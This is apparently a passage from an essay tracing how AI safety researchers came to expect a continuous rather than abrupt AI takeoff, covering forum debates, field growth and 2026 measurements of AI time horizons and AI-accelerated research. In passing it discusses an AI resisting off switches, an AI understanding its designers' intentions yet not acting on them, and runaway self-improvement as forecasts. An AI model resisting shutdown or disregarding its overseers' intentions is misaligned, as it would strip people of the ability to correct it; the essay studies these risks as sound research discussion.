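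Matthew Barnett, whose 2019 posts had helped popularise the word "continuous", described in 2023 how the field's assumptions had changed since then. He remembered people treating it as a real and important problem that an AI would do harm if its developers forgot to specify something they wanted. His example was a blog post by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov about a household robot that might break things while cleaning because nobody had told it not to. By 2023, GPT-4 mostly understood what people meant and acted on it. Barnett thought this should have made researchers more optimistic, but he expected many LessWrong users to answer that they had never considered that part hard, which he thought could border on gaslighting.

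Several people disputed Barnett's memory. A MIRI staff member pointed to a paper from MIRI's first research agenda, which said that an AI could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Barnett answered that GPT-4 did act on its designers' intentions. Another commenter found a comment, written before the language models, which argued that a method could stop robots from breaking vases and still fail for superintelligence. Barnett agreed that some people had said such things, but he remembered far fewer people predicting that human-level systems would be easy to align.

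Christiano said he had expected AI to be good at predicting what people would approve of long before it became dangerous. He admitted he had been wrong about reinforcement learning, which he had expected to take up most of the computing power. But he thought Yudkowsky had been more wrong about the order of events. He said anyone who took Yudkowsky's writing seriously would have expected useful AI research assistants to arrive much later than they did. This relates to the takeoff dispute because Christiano had predicted that weaker systems would be useful before dangerous ones existed.

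A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI had predicted the destination but not the path. The GPT series had surprised MIRI more than many other paths would have, and its earlier prediction that more computing power without deep new insights was unlikely to be the key had proved wrong. A commenter who still held much of the older view was surprised that an AI could know so much about its situation while hardly pursuing goals, but still expected trouble with off switches once AI systems did pursue them. People who had expected a jump could therefore admit that language models had surprised them and keep most of their fears.

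Barnett's recollection is one reader's memory, and he had taken a side in the dispute. It is also mainly about whether AI would follow instructions. But in a reply to Christiano, he said that the reasons for Christiano's optimism had spread much less widely than the opposite views, at least on LessWrong. If so, the arguments people associate with Yudkowsky were still more familiar there, even after the Forum and the newsletter had been promoting Christiano's work. LessWrong users are only part of the Forum's audience, though, and Christiano's argument about takeoff may have spread further than his other views.

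### Jobs, money and courses

Newcomers can change the field's average opinion even if nobody already in it changes their mind. If half of 50 researchers expect a continuous takeoff, and 150 more join, of whom 80% expect one, the share rises from 50% to 72.5%. Kirchner and colleagues found that output grew more than twentyfold, so newcomers could have had an effect like this.

Many of the new jobs involved existing AI systems. According to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, most staff at technical safety organisations worked on empirical topics such as the alignment of language models, jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and robustness. At machine-learning conferences, attacks on models were the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook them in 2023. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks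 scientific publications, found an especially big increase in safety research in 2023, though safety was still a small part of AI research.

Companies that build language models tend to hire people to make those models safer, and people who think the dangerous kind of AI will need different methods are less likely to apply. Funding has a similar effect. Mathematical research at MIRI mostly requires salaries, but experiments on large models also need a lot of computing power, so whoever pays for it partly decides what the field studies.

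Hiring explains the growth of prosaic work better than it explains beliefs about takeoff. An employee who tests language models all day may come to see progress as a series of small steps, but could equally expect an unfamiliar method to overtake those models. The first researchers to report that they had moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff did so in 2018 and 2019, before the largest growth in the counts. Hiring can't have caused those early changes, although it may have made the new view more common later.

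Later still, Ngo, who had written summaries for the newsletter, designed the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that many newcomers took from 2021 onwards. A course probably influences beginners more than a newsletter does, because they read the set texts and discuss them together. If the newsletter shaped Ngo's choice of texts, it could also have influenced people who never subscribed. But Ngo had published doubts about Christiano's argument in 2020, so there is little reason to assume that the course taught gradual takeoff as settled. Measuring the course's effect would require comparing participants' views before and after it.

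### Better arguments, or better published ones

The clearest evidence that the essays were persuasive without the Alignment Forum or the newsletter comes from Shah, the newsletter's editor. In the discussion of Barnett's recollection, he wrote that he had been "persuaded of slow takeoff" in February 2018, when the essays came out and the newsletter was not yet public.

The newsletter's influence is hard to measure because the same essays may have persuaded Shah and his subscribers separately. Suppose a survey found that regular subscribers were more likely than other researchers to expect a continuous takeoff. The newsletter might have persuaded them, or they might have already been persuaded by the essays and subscribed because they liked an editor who agreed with them. The survey results would look the same in either case.

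Essays changed Shah's forecast of takeoff, but his view of how AGI would be built changed partly because of an experiment. He had thought deep learning would not lead to AGI because it generalised too poorly. In June 2018 OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, astonished him because its methods were so simple, and he spent months trying to understand the result. By mid-2019 he held roughly the views on alignment that he still held in 2023.

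He also said he wrote *Value Learning*, one of the Forum's launch sequences, mainly because he thought people on LessWrong were much too attached to the idea of giving an AI a utility function (a formula that scores every outcome). So at least one launch sequence was meant to change readers' minds about an older approach, though not about takeoff.

Shah joined the field in late 2017, having read almost nothing about it. Within a few months he came across both essays, while the case for a jump was still scattered. The essays might have persuaded him because they made the better argument or simply because they were easier to find, so his agreement doesn't prove that they were right, or even better than the opposing arguments. It would be easier to tell why they persuaded him if MIRI had published a full reply in 2018.

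### The pace of progress in late 2026

Whether progress looked continuous in late 2026 depended on the measure. The research organisation METR measures AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long skilled people take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. METR's original estimate had been a doubling every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, so yearly growth had risen from about 3.3-fold to about 10-fold. The trend in pretraining loss for OpenAI's models changed more sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about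 seven times as fast.

This may not be the break in trend that Christiano doubted. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Two indices of general ability stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), which reported METR's tentative explanation for the gap, that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had earlier found that progress sped up on three measures but followed a straight line on a fourth.

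AI was also speeding up AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. These estimates fit Christiano's prediction that mediocre self-improvement would come before powerful self-improvement. They don't show whether the process will run away, as Yudkowsky thought it might. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it.

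Fast growth in time horizons can't settle the old dispute, because the trend doesn't show what an AI will be able to do at each point. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will go from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in nine or ten months, and to a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years. Yudkowsky and Christiano could both accept that projection and still disagree about whether AI could suddenly stop needing human researchers at one of those points. Some of the abilities it would need are also hard to measure this way. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that kind of judgement is the last ability missing, the trend on checkable tasks could stay smooth while AI's effect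 on research changed abruptly.
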